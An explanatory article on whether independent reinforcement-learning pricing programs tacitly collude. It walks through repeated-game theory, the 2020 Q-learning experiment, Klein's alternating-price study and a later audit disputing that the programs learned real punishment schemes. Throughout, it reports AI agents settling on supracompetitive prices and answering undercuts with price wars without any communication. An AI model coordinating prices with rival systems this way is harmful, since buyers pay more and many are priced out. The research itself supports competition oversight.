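# Tacit collusion by independent pricing algorithms, and what it shows about harm from several AI systems

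## How sellers compete, collude and hand pricing to software

In tacit collusion, competing sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another, without making an agreement or exchanging messages. The classic theory is about human managers. Sellers now leave much of their pricing to software, and economists and competition authorities have begun to ask whether rival sellers' programs could tacitly collude on their own.

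Pricing software uses data such as prices, sales and stock to forecast how customers will respond to different prices, then charges or recommends the price that best serves a goal such as profit. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) lists travel, entertainment, retail and online platforms among the sectors that use it. The worry about collusion became concrete when Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market and found that they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Interpreting that finding depends on older economic ideas about what counts as a competitive price and what could keep a price above it.

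### Competitive price, monopoly price and the room between them

Take two sellers of similar but not identical products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. In every round both choose a price at the same moment, and each buyer then picks one of the products or neither. In the 2020 experiment the following formula fixes the share of buyers who choose seller 1:

share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

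The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures how different the products look to buyers; as it shrinks towards zero, they become perfect substitutes. The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing, which has a value of 0, since e⁰ = 1. A seller's profit per potential buyer is its share multiplied by its margin, p − 1. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calls this kind of two-seller market the workhorse environment of the field, and its benchmark prices recur often.

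The *competitive price* is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. This is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The *monopoly price* maximises the sellers' combined profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) gives the two prices as 1.473 and 1.925. The competitive price here is well above cost because the products differ, so a seller keeps some customers even when it charges slightly more than its rivals. Any price above the competitive one is *supracompetitive*, whatever its cause.

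| Situation | Prices | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 | Buyers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.93 and 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 27% |
| Seller 1 undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 and 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 16% |

At the monopoly price of 1.93, customers who still buy pay about 0.45 more than at the competitive price of 1.47, and more than a quarter of potential buyers buy nothing. The sellers earn about 50% more. But if only one seller raises its price from 1.47 to 1.93, its profit falls from 0.223 to 0.118. Once both charge 1.93, either can raise its profit for that round to 0.412 by cutting its price to 1.66.

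Researchers use two scales to place an outcome between these benchmarks. The *profit gain* is average profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit, so 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly profit. The *price index* applies the same calculation to prices. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, the price index is 0.5 but the profit gain is about 0.71, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and hardly at all near the monopoly price. A profit gain of 70 per cent in one paper and a price index of 50 per cent in another may therefore describe the same result.

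### Why a high price can last

If the market opened for only one round, each seller would want to undercut the others, so they would not keep to the monopoly price. Sellers that meet repeatedly also have to consider how undercutting would affect their later profits. The discount factor, δ, measures how much those profits matter to a seller now. A profit of 1 in the next round counts as δ, a profit of 1 in the following round counts as δ², and so on. A patient seller has a δ close to 1.

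Suppose that both sellers follow a simple rule: charge the monopoly price as long as both have always done so, and after any undercut charge the competitive price for ever. This is the permanent threat that Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, take over from Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. With the profits of the worked example, carried to four places, a seller that keeps to the high price earns

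0.3375 + 0.3375δ + 0.3375δ² + … = 0.3375/(1 − δ)

while a seller that undercuts earns

0.4117 + 0.2229δ + 0.2229δ² + … = 0.4117 + 0.2229δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

The undercutter gains 0.074 once and then loses 0.115 in every later round, so even a fairly impatient seller earns more by keeping the high price. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95 for their programs, which makes keeping the high price worth 6.75 in total, compared with 4.65 for undercutting once and then competing permanently.

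A threat has to be credible as well as painful. Ivaldi and colleagues separately require that, once somebody has undercut, retaliating is in the retaliating seller's own interest. Reverting to the competitive price easily meets this condition, because a seller whose rival charges 1.47 can do no better than charge 1.47 too. Harsher punishments, with prices below the competitive level, also hurt the punisher, so sellers need a further reason to carry them out. Abreu (1988) provided one with rules that also punish any departure from a punishment. *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (Abreu, 1986) had already shown that the most effective symmetric punishments have a simple "stick-and-carrot" form, in which sellers endure a period of very low profits and are rewarded for going through with it by a return to cooperation.

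Punishment can also be mild and short. The laboratory study *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives participants a program that charges the monopoly price if both sellers charged it in the last round, switches to the competitive price after an undercut, and returns to the monopoly price once both sellers have charged the competitive one. In the worked example, a single round of punishment costs the undercutter 0.115δ against a gain of 0.074, so the threshold for δ rises from 0.39 to about 0.65. A short punishment deters undercutting less than a permanent one, but it lets the sellers recover from a mistake.

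All these rules are *reward-punishment schemes*, in which sellers respond to undercutting with low prices that make it unprofitable. Many economists reserve the word collusion for high prices supported by such a scheme. Calvano and colleagues follow this usage and stress that a supracompetitive price does not by itself prove collusion. Two sellers may both charge 1.93 because each would be punished for cutting its price, or because neither has discovered that a cut would be profitable. Buyers pay the same in either case, but a seller who found a better pricing program could profit from it only in the second.

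### What helps and what hinders

Fast reactions make undercutting less attractive. If the rival in the worked example took several rounds to respond, the undercutter would collect 0.412 in each of them. With δ at 0.95, undercutting becomes worthwhile only if it goes unanswered for 19 rounds, and a rival that reprices every round can respond well before then. Buyers can make undercutting more attractive by ordering in bulk. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the American government's vaccine purchases, which make each contract more tempting to win and delay the next chance to retaliate.

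A seller can react to a rival's price cut only if it notices the cut. Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats collusion mainly as a policing problem, in which sellers cannot see each other's prices and have to infer secret discounts from the customers they lose. Widespread discounting is hard to hide, but a few discounts to large buyers may stay secret. If each discounted customer brings a 1 per cent chance that some rival hears of it, there is a 63 per cent chance that a rival hears of at least one of 100 such discounts. Hidden prices also produce false alarms, because a seller who loses sales to a slump in demand may suspect a cheat. The threat of a price war deters cheating only if sellers also start one when weak demand caused the lost sales. In Ivaldi and colleagues' version of this model, collusion becomes impossible once the chance of a collapse in demand exceeds one half.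 Online shops remove much of the problem by posting their prices. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon's data interface lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product.

Collusion is harder with more sellers because each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, and so has less to lose, and because an undercutter can draw customers from more rivals. For identical products under the permanent threat, the threshold for δ with n sellers is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.75 for four. In the worked example, where products differ, a third seller raises the threshold from 0.39 to about 0.49. Stigler reached a similar conclusion by looking at detection. He found that the total incentive to cut prices secretly grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals.

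Software plausibly affects the first two of these factors, since it monitors prices continuously and changes them quickly. The OECD reports that Japan's competition authority reached this conclusion in 2021. France's Autorité de la concurrence and Germany's Bundeskartellamt were more cautious in their joint study, *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), where they wrote that the net effect on the stability of collusion is uncertain in advance and depends on the market.

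The theory shows that patient sellers *can* sustain high prices, but not how they reach them, whether they will, or which of the many possible high prices they would settle on. At δ = 0.95, the formula for identical products would allow up to twenty sellers to sustain the monopoly price, but few people would expect twenty sellers to reach it unaided. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, therefore separate starting a collusive arrangement from running it. In their terms, economists call collusion *explicit* if the firms communicate or make payments to each other at either stage, and *tacit* otherwise. (Lawyers draw the line somewhat differently.) Two petrol stations that see each other's signs and can change prices instantly might start and sustain collusion without communicating. Green and colleagues think such cases are rare, and expect that most firms would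 have to talk at least once. Learning programs offer another way to start, by trial and error.

### Programs that learn what to charge

Much pricing software follows rules that people wrote, such as "stay 1 per cent below the cheapest rival". A *reinforcement learning* program instead tries actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually favours the actions that have brought the most reward. It needs no prior knowledge of costs or demand. In pricing, the actions are the prices the program may charge, and the reward is its own seller's profit, with no weight given to the rival's profit.

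The *state* is the information the program uses to choose a price. In the 2020 experiment, it consists of the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. After training, the program is in effect a list, called a policy, that assigns a price to every possible state. Part of a policy might be "If both charged 1.93, charge 1.93; if the rival charged 1.66, charge 1.47", which is also part of a reward-punishment scheme. A program cannot learn this kind of rule if its state leaves out past prices.

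The program also has to try prices that look bad so far, which is called *exploration*, because otherwise it may never learn that they are good. In a common design, the program picks prices at random almost all the time at first, and less often as training goes on. Exploration reduces profit while it lasts. An undercut tried at random brings a good profit in that round, but whether the program learns to undercut depends on what the rival charges afterwards and on the discount factor, which designers build into the program's goal just as theorists build it into the seller's. Q-learning, the simple method that Calvano and colleagues used, records what the program has learned in a table with one entry for each action in each state.

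A single Q-learning program in an environment with fixed rules provably finds the best policy under certain conditions. The proof does not apply to two learning sellers, because each is part of the other's environment and changes as it explores and learns. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the pair will settle on stable policies, or that each will end with a *best response*, the policy that earns it the most given what the other does. Researchers have to run the programs and inspect the result. For example, they can switch off the learning and test the *frozen policies* that remain by forcing one seller to undercut and watching how the other responds.

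### Who runs the software

Software can be involved in high prices in three different ways. In the simplest, people agree on prices and use a program to carry out the agreement. British authorities found in 2016 that two sellers of posters and frames, Trod and GBE, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace and had set their repricing software accordingly. American prosecutors brought a similar case over posters. The software made the cartel easier to run because, as the OECD explains, it reduces accidental deviations and adjusts prices without new negotiations. But the collusion was explicit and began with people, and competition authorities treat it like any other price-fixing.

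*Shared pricing software* is a program that one supplier provides to several competitors. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies collusion, writes in the CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2026) that hotel chains, petrol stations and insurers increasingly buy help with pricing from data analytics companies. The supplier may apply the same method for all its customers or draw on data pooled from them. Either practice can align competitors' prices, even if the programs never learn to respond to each other. The arrangement matters mainly in law, where people dispute whether competitors who knowingly rely on the same supplier have agreed to anything.

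With *separate software*, each seller runs its own pricing program. No common supplier pools data or recommends prices, and the people involved have no contact. If prices rise above the competitive level, the cause must be how the programs learn and how they react to publicly visible prices. The 2020 experiment used this setting, the one in which independent algorithms could collude tacitly in the strict sense. Competition law is hard to apply here because it generally leaves a firm free to adapt to what its rivals visibly do.

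In 2025 the OECD still described the risk of pricing algorithms learning to collude as hypothetical, for lack of cases, and businesses that Japan's competition authority consulted thought parallel conduct by such algorithms "somewhat unrealistic". Doubters point out that learning takes a long time and may mean tolerating losses, that real markets keep changing, and that rival firms use different programs. These objections concern how easily programs could learn to collude in a real market, and a simulation can still test whether they can do it at all.

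## The 2020 experiment: Q-learning sellers reach high prices

Calvano and colleagues published the founding experiment on this question in the *American Economic Review* in October 2020. They let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in the two-seller market described above, and the programs' profits rose most of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. They then examined the trained programs and concluded that the threat of punishment kept prices high. Later researchers, including Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, have reproduced the high prices but dispute that conclusion.

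### An earlier experiment with quantities

In a simulation twelve years earlier, Q-learning firms had already produced less than they would in competition. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, studied firms that choose how much to produce in a market where the price falls as total output grows. Two firms would together produce 24 units in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 18 if they maximised their joint profit. Programs with no memory of earlier rounds ended up producing a total of between 20.8 and 22.8 units, depending on how quickly they learned.

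Programs without memory cannot punish undercutting, so Calvano and colleagues suspected that these firms had failed to learn their best policy. They add that output fell even further without memory or foresight than with them. The full results, reprinted in Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* (2011), are mixed. At the same learning rate, four firms produced less without memory (22.1) than with both memory and foresight (23.8), but two firms produced more (20.8 compared with 19.6).

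Waltman and Kaymak explain the low output with a simpler case, in which two firms without memory choose between high and low output. If both produce little, one firm's experiment with high output can be enough to end the arrangement. If both produce a lot, they normally have to try low output in the same round to escape. The firms still spend most of their time at low output, because in this version of Q-learning a program rarely tries an action that looks much worse than its current one. If an action's estimated value is lower by D, the chance that a firm tries it is roughly e^(−D/T), where T is the general tendency to experiment, and the chance that both firms do so at once is roughly e^(−2D/T). D is more than twice as large when both produce little as when both produce a lot, so it is rarer for one firm to try high output in the first situation than for both to try low output at once in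 the second. When Waltman and Kaymak fixed the rate of experimentation instead, the firms typically spent most of their time at high output.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, suggest another cause, that exploration faded too quickly for the programs to learn properly. Researchers had to examine the policies behind the prices to settle whether programs had learned to collude.

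### How the programs learn

Each program can charge any of 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, about 0.04 apart. The list starts slightly below the competitive price and ends slightly above the monopoly price, but contains neither exactly. Since the state consists of both sellers' prices in the previous round, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. A program's table therefore has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

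The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit a seller will earn if it charges price a in state s and chooses the best-looking price from then on. After every round the program revises a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one round's experience moves the estimate. In the main setting α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Suppose that the entry stands at 5.0, the seller earns 0.33, and the highest entry in the state that follows is 5.2. The revised entry is then

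0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.33 + 0.95 × 5.2) = 4.25 + 0.79 = 5.04.

The round's profit plus the estimated value of later rounds comes to 5.27. This is above the program's previous estimate of 5.0, so the program raises its estimate by 15 per cent of the difference. By comparison, competing for ever is worth 4.46 in this market, and sharing the monopoly profit for ever is worth 6.75.

The same rule can teach a program not to undercut. Suppose both sellers have been charging the monopoly price and one cuts its price, earning 0.41 in that round. If the rival then reacts so harshly that the highest entry in the next state is only 6.0, the undercut is worth 0.41 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.11, compared with 6.75 for keeping the monopoly price. The program needs no instructions about punishment, because the lower value of the next state feeds back into the entry for undercutting. This works only if the rival already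 reacts this way, and the rival is learning at the same time.

Calvano and colleagues start each table with the profits a seller would earn against a rival that chose prices at random for ever. The programs pick every price at random at first, and the chance of a random pick then falls exponentially. In the main setting, it is 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds, 14 per cent after 500,000 and 2 per cent after a million. Random picks alone revise each entry about 20 times on average, which reduces the weight of its starting value to about 4 per cent.

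A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and the speed at which random experimentation faded.

### The prices they reach

The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across all those combinations, and about 85 per cent in the main setting. If both sellers charged the same price, a profit gain of 85 per cent would mean a price of about 1.77, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

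In 28 per cent of sessions, both programs settled on the same constant price, and in another 37 per cent they settled on two different constant prices. The rest ended in cycles. Most cycles lasted two rounds, and some may hover around a price that is missing from the list. The longer cycles, in 12 per cent of sessions, had a somewhat lower profit gain of 79 per cent. The authors think they may reflect how hard it is to coordinate by trial and error.

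To check whether the programs were missing profitable price cuts, Calvano and colleagues calculated the best response to each trained rival, holding the rival's policy fixed. In about half of the sessions of the main setting, both programs were playing a best response at the prices they actually charged. Otherwise they usually came close, and the average loss was 0.2 per cent of discounted profit. The programs very rarely had a best response for all 225 states, including those that never came up in normal play. But the losses at the usual prices were small enough that a firm would have little reason to discard the program, so Calvano and colleagues regard the high prices as a possible antitrust problem and not just a software fault.

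### The forced undercut

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers took one program in each trained pair and forced it, for one round, to charge the price that would earn it the most in that round, given the rival's usual price. Then they let both programs return to their learned policies.

The rival cut its price in the next round. Both sellers then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases prices were back at the old level after five to seven rounds. The undercut lost money overall in more than 95 per cent of cases.

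Among sessions in which both sellers settled on the same price, the most common price was 1.78. By the demand formula of the previous section, each seller earns 0.323 per round at that price. A seller that makes the best single-round undercut, to about 1.61, earns 0.355 in that round. The rival then charges about 1.54, and the undercutter moves to roughly the same price. The undercutter now earns only about 0.25, so the first round of the price war alone costs it more than twice what it gained. Calvano and colleagues put the total loss at 3 to 4 per cent of discounted profit.

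None of the programs learned the textbook threat to keep prices low forever after an undercut. The authors think exploration explains this. Under such a threat, the first random undercut would trap both programs at low prices until further random choices freed them. The learned pattern looks more like Abreu's stick and carrot, but it is milder, since prices stay well above the competitive level during the price war. The sellers also return to high prices gradually instead of all at once.

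Researchers can run this kind of test because they can look up or trigger a trained program's response to any situation, which nobody can do with a human manager. Calvano and colleagues therefore suggest that authorities could obtain and test real pricing software.

### The case for calling it collusion

A fall in prices followed by a recovery does not by itself establish a reward-punishment scheme. Two programs might drift back to their usual prices after any disturbance, whether or not this deters price cuts. The authors give two main arguments against the drift explanation.

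The high prices largely disappeared when collusion could not work. Programs without memory had a profit gain only slightly above the roughly 12 per cent that comes from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the coarse list. The gain also fell when programs gave less weight to future profits, from over 80 per cent at a discount factor of 0.95 to 16 per cent at 0.35. It rose a little again at still lower values, which theory does not predict. The researchers attribute this rise to the discount factor also changing how quickly new experience displaces old.

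The 2023 follow-up by Calvano and colleagues repeated the comparison with identical products, which leave a competitive seller almost no margin. Programs without memory that explored at random nearly always settled on the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory priced competitively when they gave little weight to future profits, and earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit when they gave them a lot of weight.

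This is good evidence that memory and foresight matter, but the programs being compared differ in more than their ability to punish. A program without memory has 15 entries to learn instead of 3,375. With the same amount of exploration, it tests each entry far more often, so it is much less likely to overlook a profitable price cut.

The other argument concerns small undercuts. When both sellers were charging 1.78 and Calvano and colleagues forced one of them down to 1.74, both sellers' prices fell much further, to about 1.55, before recovering. If the programs were merely drifting back to normal, prices should have risen from 1.74. The rival cut its price by about 13 per cent whether the undercut had been large or small. The undercutter also lowered its price as soon as it could set its own price again, even though the rival's last price had been high. They infer that its policy anticipated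 the price war. Across settings, harsher responses went with higher profit gains (a correlation of 0.76).

The overshoot rules out a smooth slide back to the usual prices, but not policies that prescribe low prices in nearly every state except the usual one, whatever caused the departure. In 92 per cent of sessions, the programs returned to their long-run prices from every possible state, including states in which both had departed from those prices. In the session that the authors plot in detail, the programs charged low prices before returning. The authors count this as a sign of robust cooperation, but it also left open whether the programs respond to undercutting in particular, which was later disputed.

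### Changing the market

Calvano and colleagues next altered the market, one feature at a time.

| Change to the main setting | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Random demand, moderate swings | 80% |
| Random demand, larger swings | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
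| Identical products | above 77% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |

The profit gain fell with more sellers, as theory predicts, but this may be partly because the programs learned less well. Each program's table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When the researchers let three programs explore more, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 per cent. In early laboratory markets with human sellers, collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, but in some later experiments groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs.

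Unequal costs should also make collusion harder, because the sellers have to agree on how to divide the profit as well as on how high prices should be. When one seller's cost was only 0.25, it would have made 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined sales at competitive prices, yet the profit gain still reached 71 per cent, and the less efficient seller got a disproportionate share of it. To maximise their joint profit, the sellers would have to shift sales to the one with lower costs, but the other would lose profit and the programs have no way to compensate it. The paper therefore suggests that the lower profit gain has more to do with how the profit is divided than with a failure to coordinate.

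In the tests with random demand, the appeal of buying nothing changed every round, and the programs set their prices before that round's demand was known. In the harder version, the term for buying nothing in the demand formula, normally 1, varied randomly among 0.37, 1 and 2.72. The programs still kept 70 per cent of the extra profit, perhaps because they could observe each other's prices, whereas sellers in Stigler's theory have to infer undercutting from lost sales.

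Entry and exit weakened the evidence for a working reward-punishment scheme most, leaving it much weaker than in the main setting. In these markets, an additional seller came and went at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. Both programs played best responses in fewer than 10 per cent of sessions, punishments were mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Profits still stayed far above the competitive level.

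### Sellers that take turns

Real sellers seldom change their prices at the same moment, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs take turns, with each price lasting two rounds. Each program chooses its price based only on the rival's current price. That price is the rival's latest move, so the program can punish the rival without a record of earlier rounds.

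Klein's market is otherwise simpler than the one in the 2020 experiment. The products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets all the customers, and production costs nothing. Sellers choose from seven prices between 0 and 1, so the table has just 49 entries. At the monopoly price of 0.5, each seller earns 0.125 per round. Klein's competitive benchmark is a profit of 0.061, the average in a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other down to the lowest price and then start again from the top. Klein uses this instead of the one-shot Nash equilibrium because patient sellers that take turns would not keep prices at cost.

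After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above this benchmark. In 241 of them, both sellers charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to undercut the other in those 241 runs, prices spiraled downward and then returned to the monopoly price, and the undercutter lost more than it had gained. In each run the price jumped back up all at once, but the average over all runs shows a gradual recovery because the jump came after a different number of rounds in each.

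The result depended heavily on the number of prices. With 25 possible prices instead of seven, almost no runs ended in equilibrium. Most ended in cycles where the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price. Economists call these Edgeworth cycles, and have observed similar patterns at petrol stations. In Klein's runs the same seller always made the costly jump, while the other waited for it and earned more. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but the seller that kept resetting the cycle could generally have earned more with a different policy. The cycles are therefore weaker evidence of collusion than the fixed prices, because a firm would have a reason to replace a program that keeps earning less than it could.

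Klein also found that the programs did no better than people in a similar laboratory market. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that high prices depend on one particular timing of moves. The underlying strategies may be less robust, since the clean equilibria in Klein's market largely disappeared when the programs had more prices to choose from.

### Years of learning and unfamiliar rivals

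All these results describe programs that have finished learning. Calvano and colleagues report that this took an average of 850,000 rounds at one setting in the middle of the range they tested, which would be about eight years if each round lasted five minutes. It took about 400,000 rounds with little exploration and several million with a lot. Q-learning is slow because it revises one entry at a time, and because neither program's strategy can stabilize while the other is still picking many of its prices at random.

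Profits do begin to rise before learning is complete. They are also high at the start, but only because a price picked at random from the list is on average well above the competitive one. To allow for this, Calvano and colleagues calculated what the sellers would earn if they charged the competitive price whenever they were not exploring. Actual profits exceeded that figure early on, though modestly at first. Even so, *Artificial Collusion*, a later analysis of how Q-learning works, concludes that the programs can learn collusive equilibria only over periods too long to matter to a firm.

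A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation before using it. One session takes a few seconds of computing time. Developers trained AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, largely by having it play against itself. But a good price depends on how a particular rival will respond, unlike a strong move in Go, which works against almost anyone.

Calvano and colleagues split up the trained pairs and matched each program with one from another session to test how much of the learning carried over. They switched off exploration but let the programs go on learning. The average profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, which means the programs had learned to coordinate almost exclusively with their original partners. The gain then recovered almost to its old level, and the programs settled down in less than a tenth of the time they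 had originally needed.

That is fast for Q-learning, but still slow for a business. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the new pairs needed tens of thousands of rounds, which firms would have to go through with real profits at stake. At five minutes a round, 20,000 rounds take about ten weeks. The new partners also had the advantage of being the same kind of program, trained in the same market. Calvano and colleagues leave open whether different kinds of learning programs could coordinate at all, and they did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand. If a rival lowers its price after such a change, a program that cannot observe the cause has no simple way to tell whether the rival is undercutting it or just responding to lower costs.

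## Re-examining the 2020 result: do the agents punish undercutting?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined whether the price wars in the 2020 experiment were punishment for undercutting. They trained 1,024 new pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market, then switched off the learning and tested the resulting policies. They reproduced the high prices and the price wars but concluded that the programs had not learned a reward-punishment scheme.

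The new pairs reached an average price index of 0.67, or a price of about 1.78, which is a fifth above the competitive price. This is consistent with the 2020 profit gain of 85 per cent. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut for a round, the rival cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. In 98 per cent of pairs, both sellers then returned to their old prices, after about five rounds on average. The undercutter gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards, and undercutting was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

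The training differed slightly from the original. Each pair learned for two million rounds, with prices reset to random values every 10,000 rounds, whereas the 2020 sessions ran until the policies stopped changing. As a check, the researchers trained five more pairs using the original stopping rule and repeated the tests on them.

### Price rises and unfamiliar opponents

If the low prices are a penalty for undercutting, raising a price should not trigger them. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had found that price rises also set off price wars, and the 2026 audit confirmed this. When one seller raised its price to the monopoly level for one round, the rival cut its own price to about 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then recovered just as they do after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin also observed programs that settled on outcomes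 worse for the sellers than competition and penalized departures from them.

This does not rule out deterrence, because a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price still makes undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that the textbook strategy of permanent punishment also punishes price rises, but they admitted it was puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error. A human cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging too much, so the finding weakens the comparison with human collusion more than it weakens the claim that undercutting is unprofitable.

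Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next matched each program with a scripted opponent that charges a cooperative price until it is undercut, then switches permanently to the competitive price. A seller that understood this threat would not undercut. Yet 77 per cent of the programs did so within four rounds and never restored cooperation. However, trained pairs settle on many different prices, so any common starting price would be unfamiliar to most of the programs, and they may simply have reacted as they do to any disturbance. The result is better evidence that the programs lack a general understanding of threats than that they fail to punish their own partners.

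Another test measured the rank correlation between each program's reactions and the most profitable single-round replies to the rival's last price. It averaged only 0.18. But a strict trigger rule, which charges the competitive price after any departure from 1.78, would score only about 0.1, so a low correlation is little evidence about whether the programs punish. The researchers also wrote a temporary and a permanent punishment rule by hand in the same table format. Both worked as intended, so the programs' tables were large enough to hold such a rule.

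### One destination from every starting point

When both policies are frozen, each pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so the prices must eventually repeat. The long-run pattern can depend on the starting prices, but in 914 of the 1,024 pairs of policies (89 per cent), every starting point led to the same long-run prices or the same cycle.

The 2020 experiment had found a similar return to the original prices in 92 per cent of sessions, which Calvano and colleagues took as a sign of robust cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the return cannot be evidence that the agents respond to undercutting, because these policies lead back to the same prices whatever the disturbance. They ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers, and prices also returned to their original levels in 70 per cent of those trials. With the trained pairs,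 prices returned in 99 per cent of trials and took 5 rounds instead of 14.

However, a return to the monopoly price from every state does not show whether the agents punish undercutting. Prices also return to that level from every state when both sellers use the simple program from the laboratory study described earlier, which punishes an undercut for one round and then forgives it.

In the 2020 experiment, a small forced cut led to a much larger fall in prices, and this overshoot is harder to dismiss. But each program looks up its price in a table, so even a small cut moves both programs to a different entry, which can hold any price. The main question is why those entries so often hold low prices.

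The overshoot could be punishment, but it could also come from how the programs are trained. They visit most of the 225 states mainly in the early rounds, while both are still choosing prices at random. In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel calculate that the best price against a random rival in this market is 1.58. Entries learned mostly in that period would favour prices near 1.58, and would pull both sellers down after a small undercut, a large one or a price rise. This is a conjecture, but it would explain the overshoot without punishment. The overshoot is still good evidence that a brief undercut is costly, but it is weaker evidence that punishment is the reason.

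### New partners

If each program had learned a strategy that didn't depend on its training partner, that strategy should also work with a new one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen programs from different training runs in 2,000 random pairings, and the average price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell almost as far, to 0.14, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Programs that had learned to charge the same price therefore still had incompatible strategies for reaching it.

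Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in 2020, but they let the programs go on learning, so the new pairs gradually recovered. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, were the first to swap partners with learning switched off. In a version of the market with 20 prices, they found that prices fell back to the competitive level on average, even when the training runs differed only in their random numbers. They call this overfitting, the usual machine-learning term for when a program adapts so closely to its training conditions that it fails outside them.

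A failure to carry over to new partners does not by itself rule out collusion in the original pairs. Two people can keep to a private arrangement that neither could reproduce with a stranger. The swaps are more useful for predicting what would happen in a market, where a program trained in a simulation would face rivals it had never encountered.

### Profitable plans that the forced undercut misses

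*Artificial Collusion* gives a small example of how the forced-undercut test can mislead. Suppose two sellers can charge only the competitive or the monopoly price, and both normally charge the monopoly price. Seller 2 answers an undercut with one round at the low price. Seller 1 ignores its rival's undercuts, but after undercutting, it charges the low price for one more round before returning to the monopoly price. If a researcher forces seller 1 to undercut, both prices drop and then recover, and seller 1 loses money at any discount factor above 0.27. This looks like a working reward-punishment scheme, but seller 2 could undercut forever without any response, earning 0.368 per round instead of 0.338. Testing seller 2 as well would expose the problem in this example, but with 15 prices there are far too many possible policies to check each one.

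In the same simplified market, den Boer and his co-authors could examine all 256 pairs of policies. In 1,000 simulations, 41 per cent of pairs ended in the forgiving equilibrium and 2 per cent in the permanent threat, the two kinds of equilibrium that involve punishment. Another 4 per cent ended in permanent competition. The other 53 per cent were not in equilibrium, yet across all the simulations both sellers charged the high price about three-quarters of the time. They conclude that high prices and a price war are not enough to prove that pairs with 15 prices collude, but they do not infer that most of those pairs also fail to collude.

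Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the 15-price market directly. They froze one seller's policy, which made its response to each price predictable, and computed the other seller's most profitable plan over all future rounds. On average, this plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response, and in just one pair both were. For the five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, but the 2020 study found an average loss of only 0.2 per cent from not playing a best response, and about half of its sessions were in equilibrium.

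According to the audit, the two papers measured different things. In its interpretation, the 2020 calculation let a seller change one price and then return to its learned policy, and it checked such changes only at the prices the pair normally charged. A seller can pass this test and still miss a profitable plan that requires several unfamiliar moves in a row.

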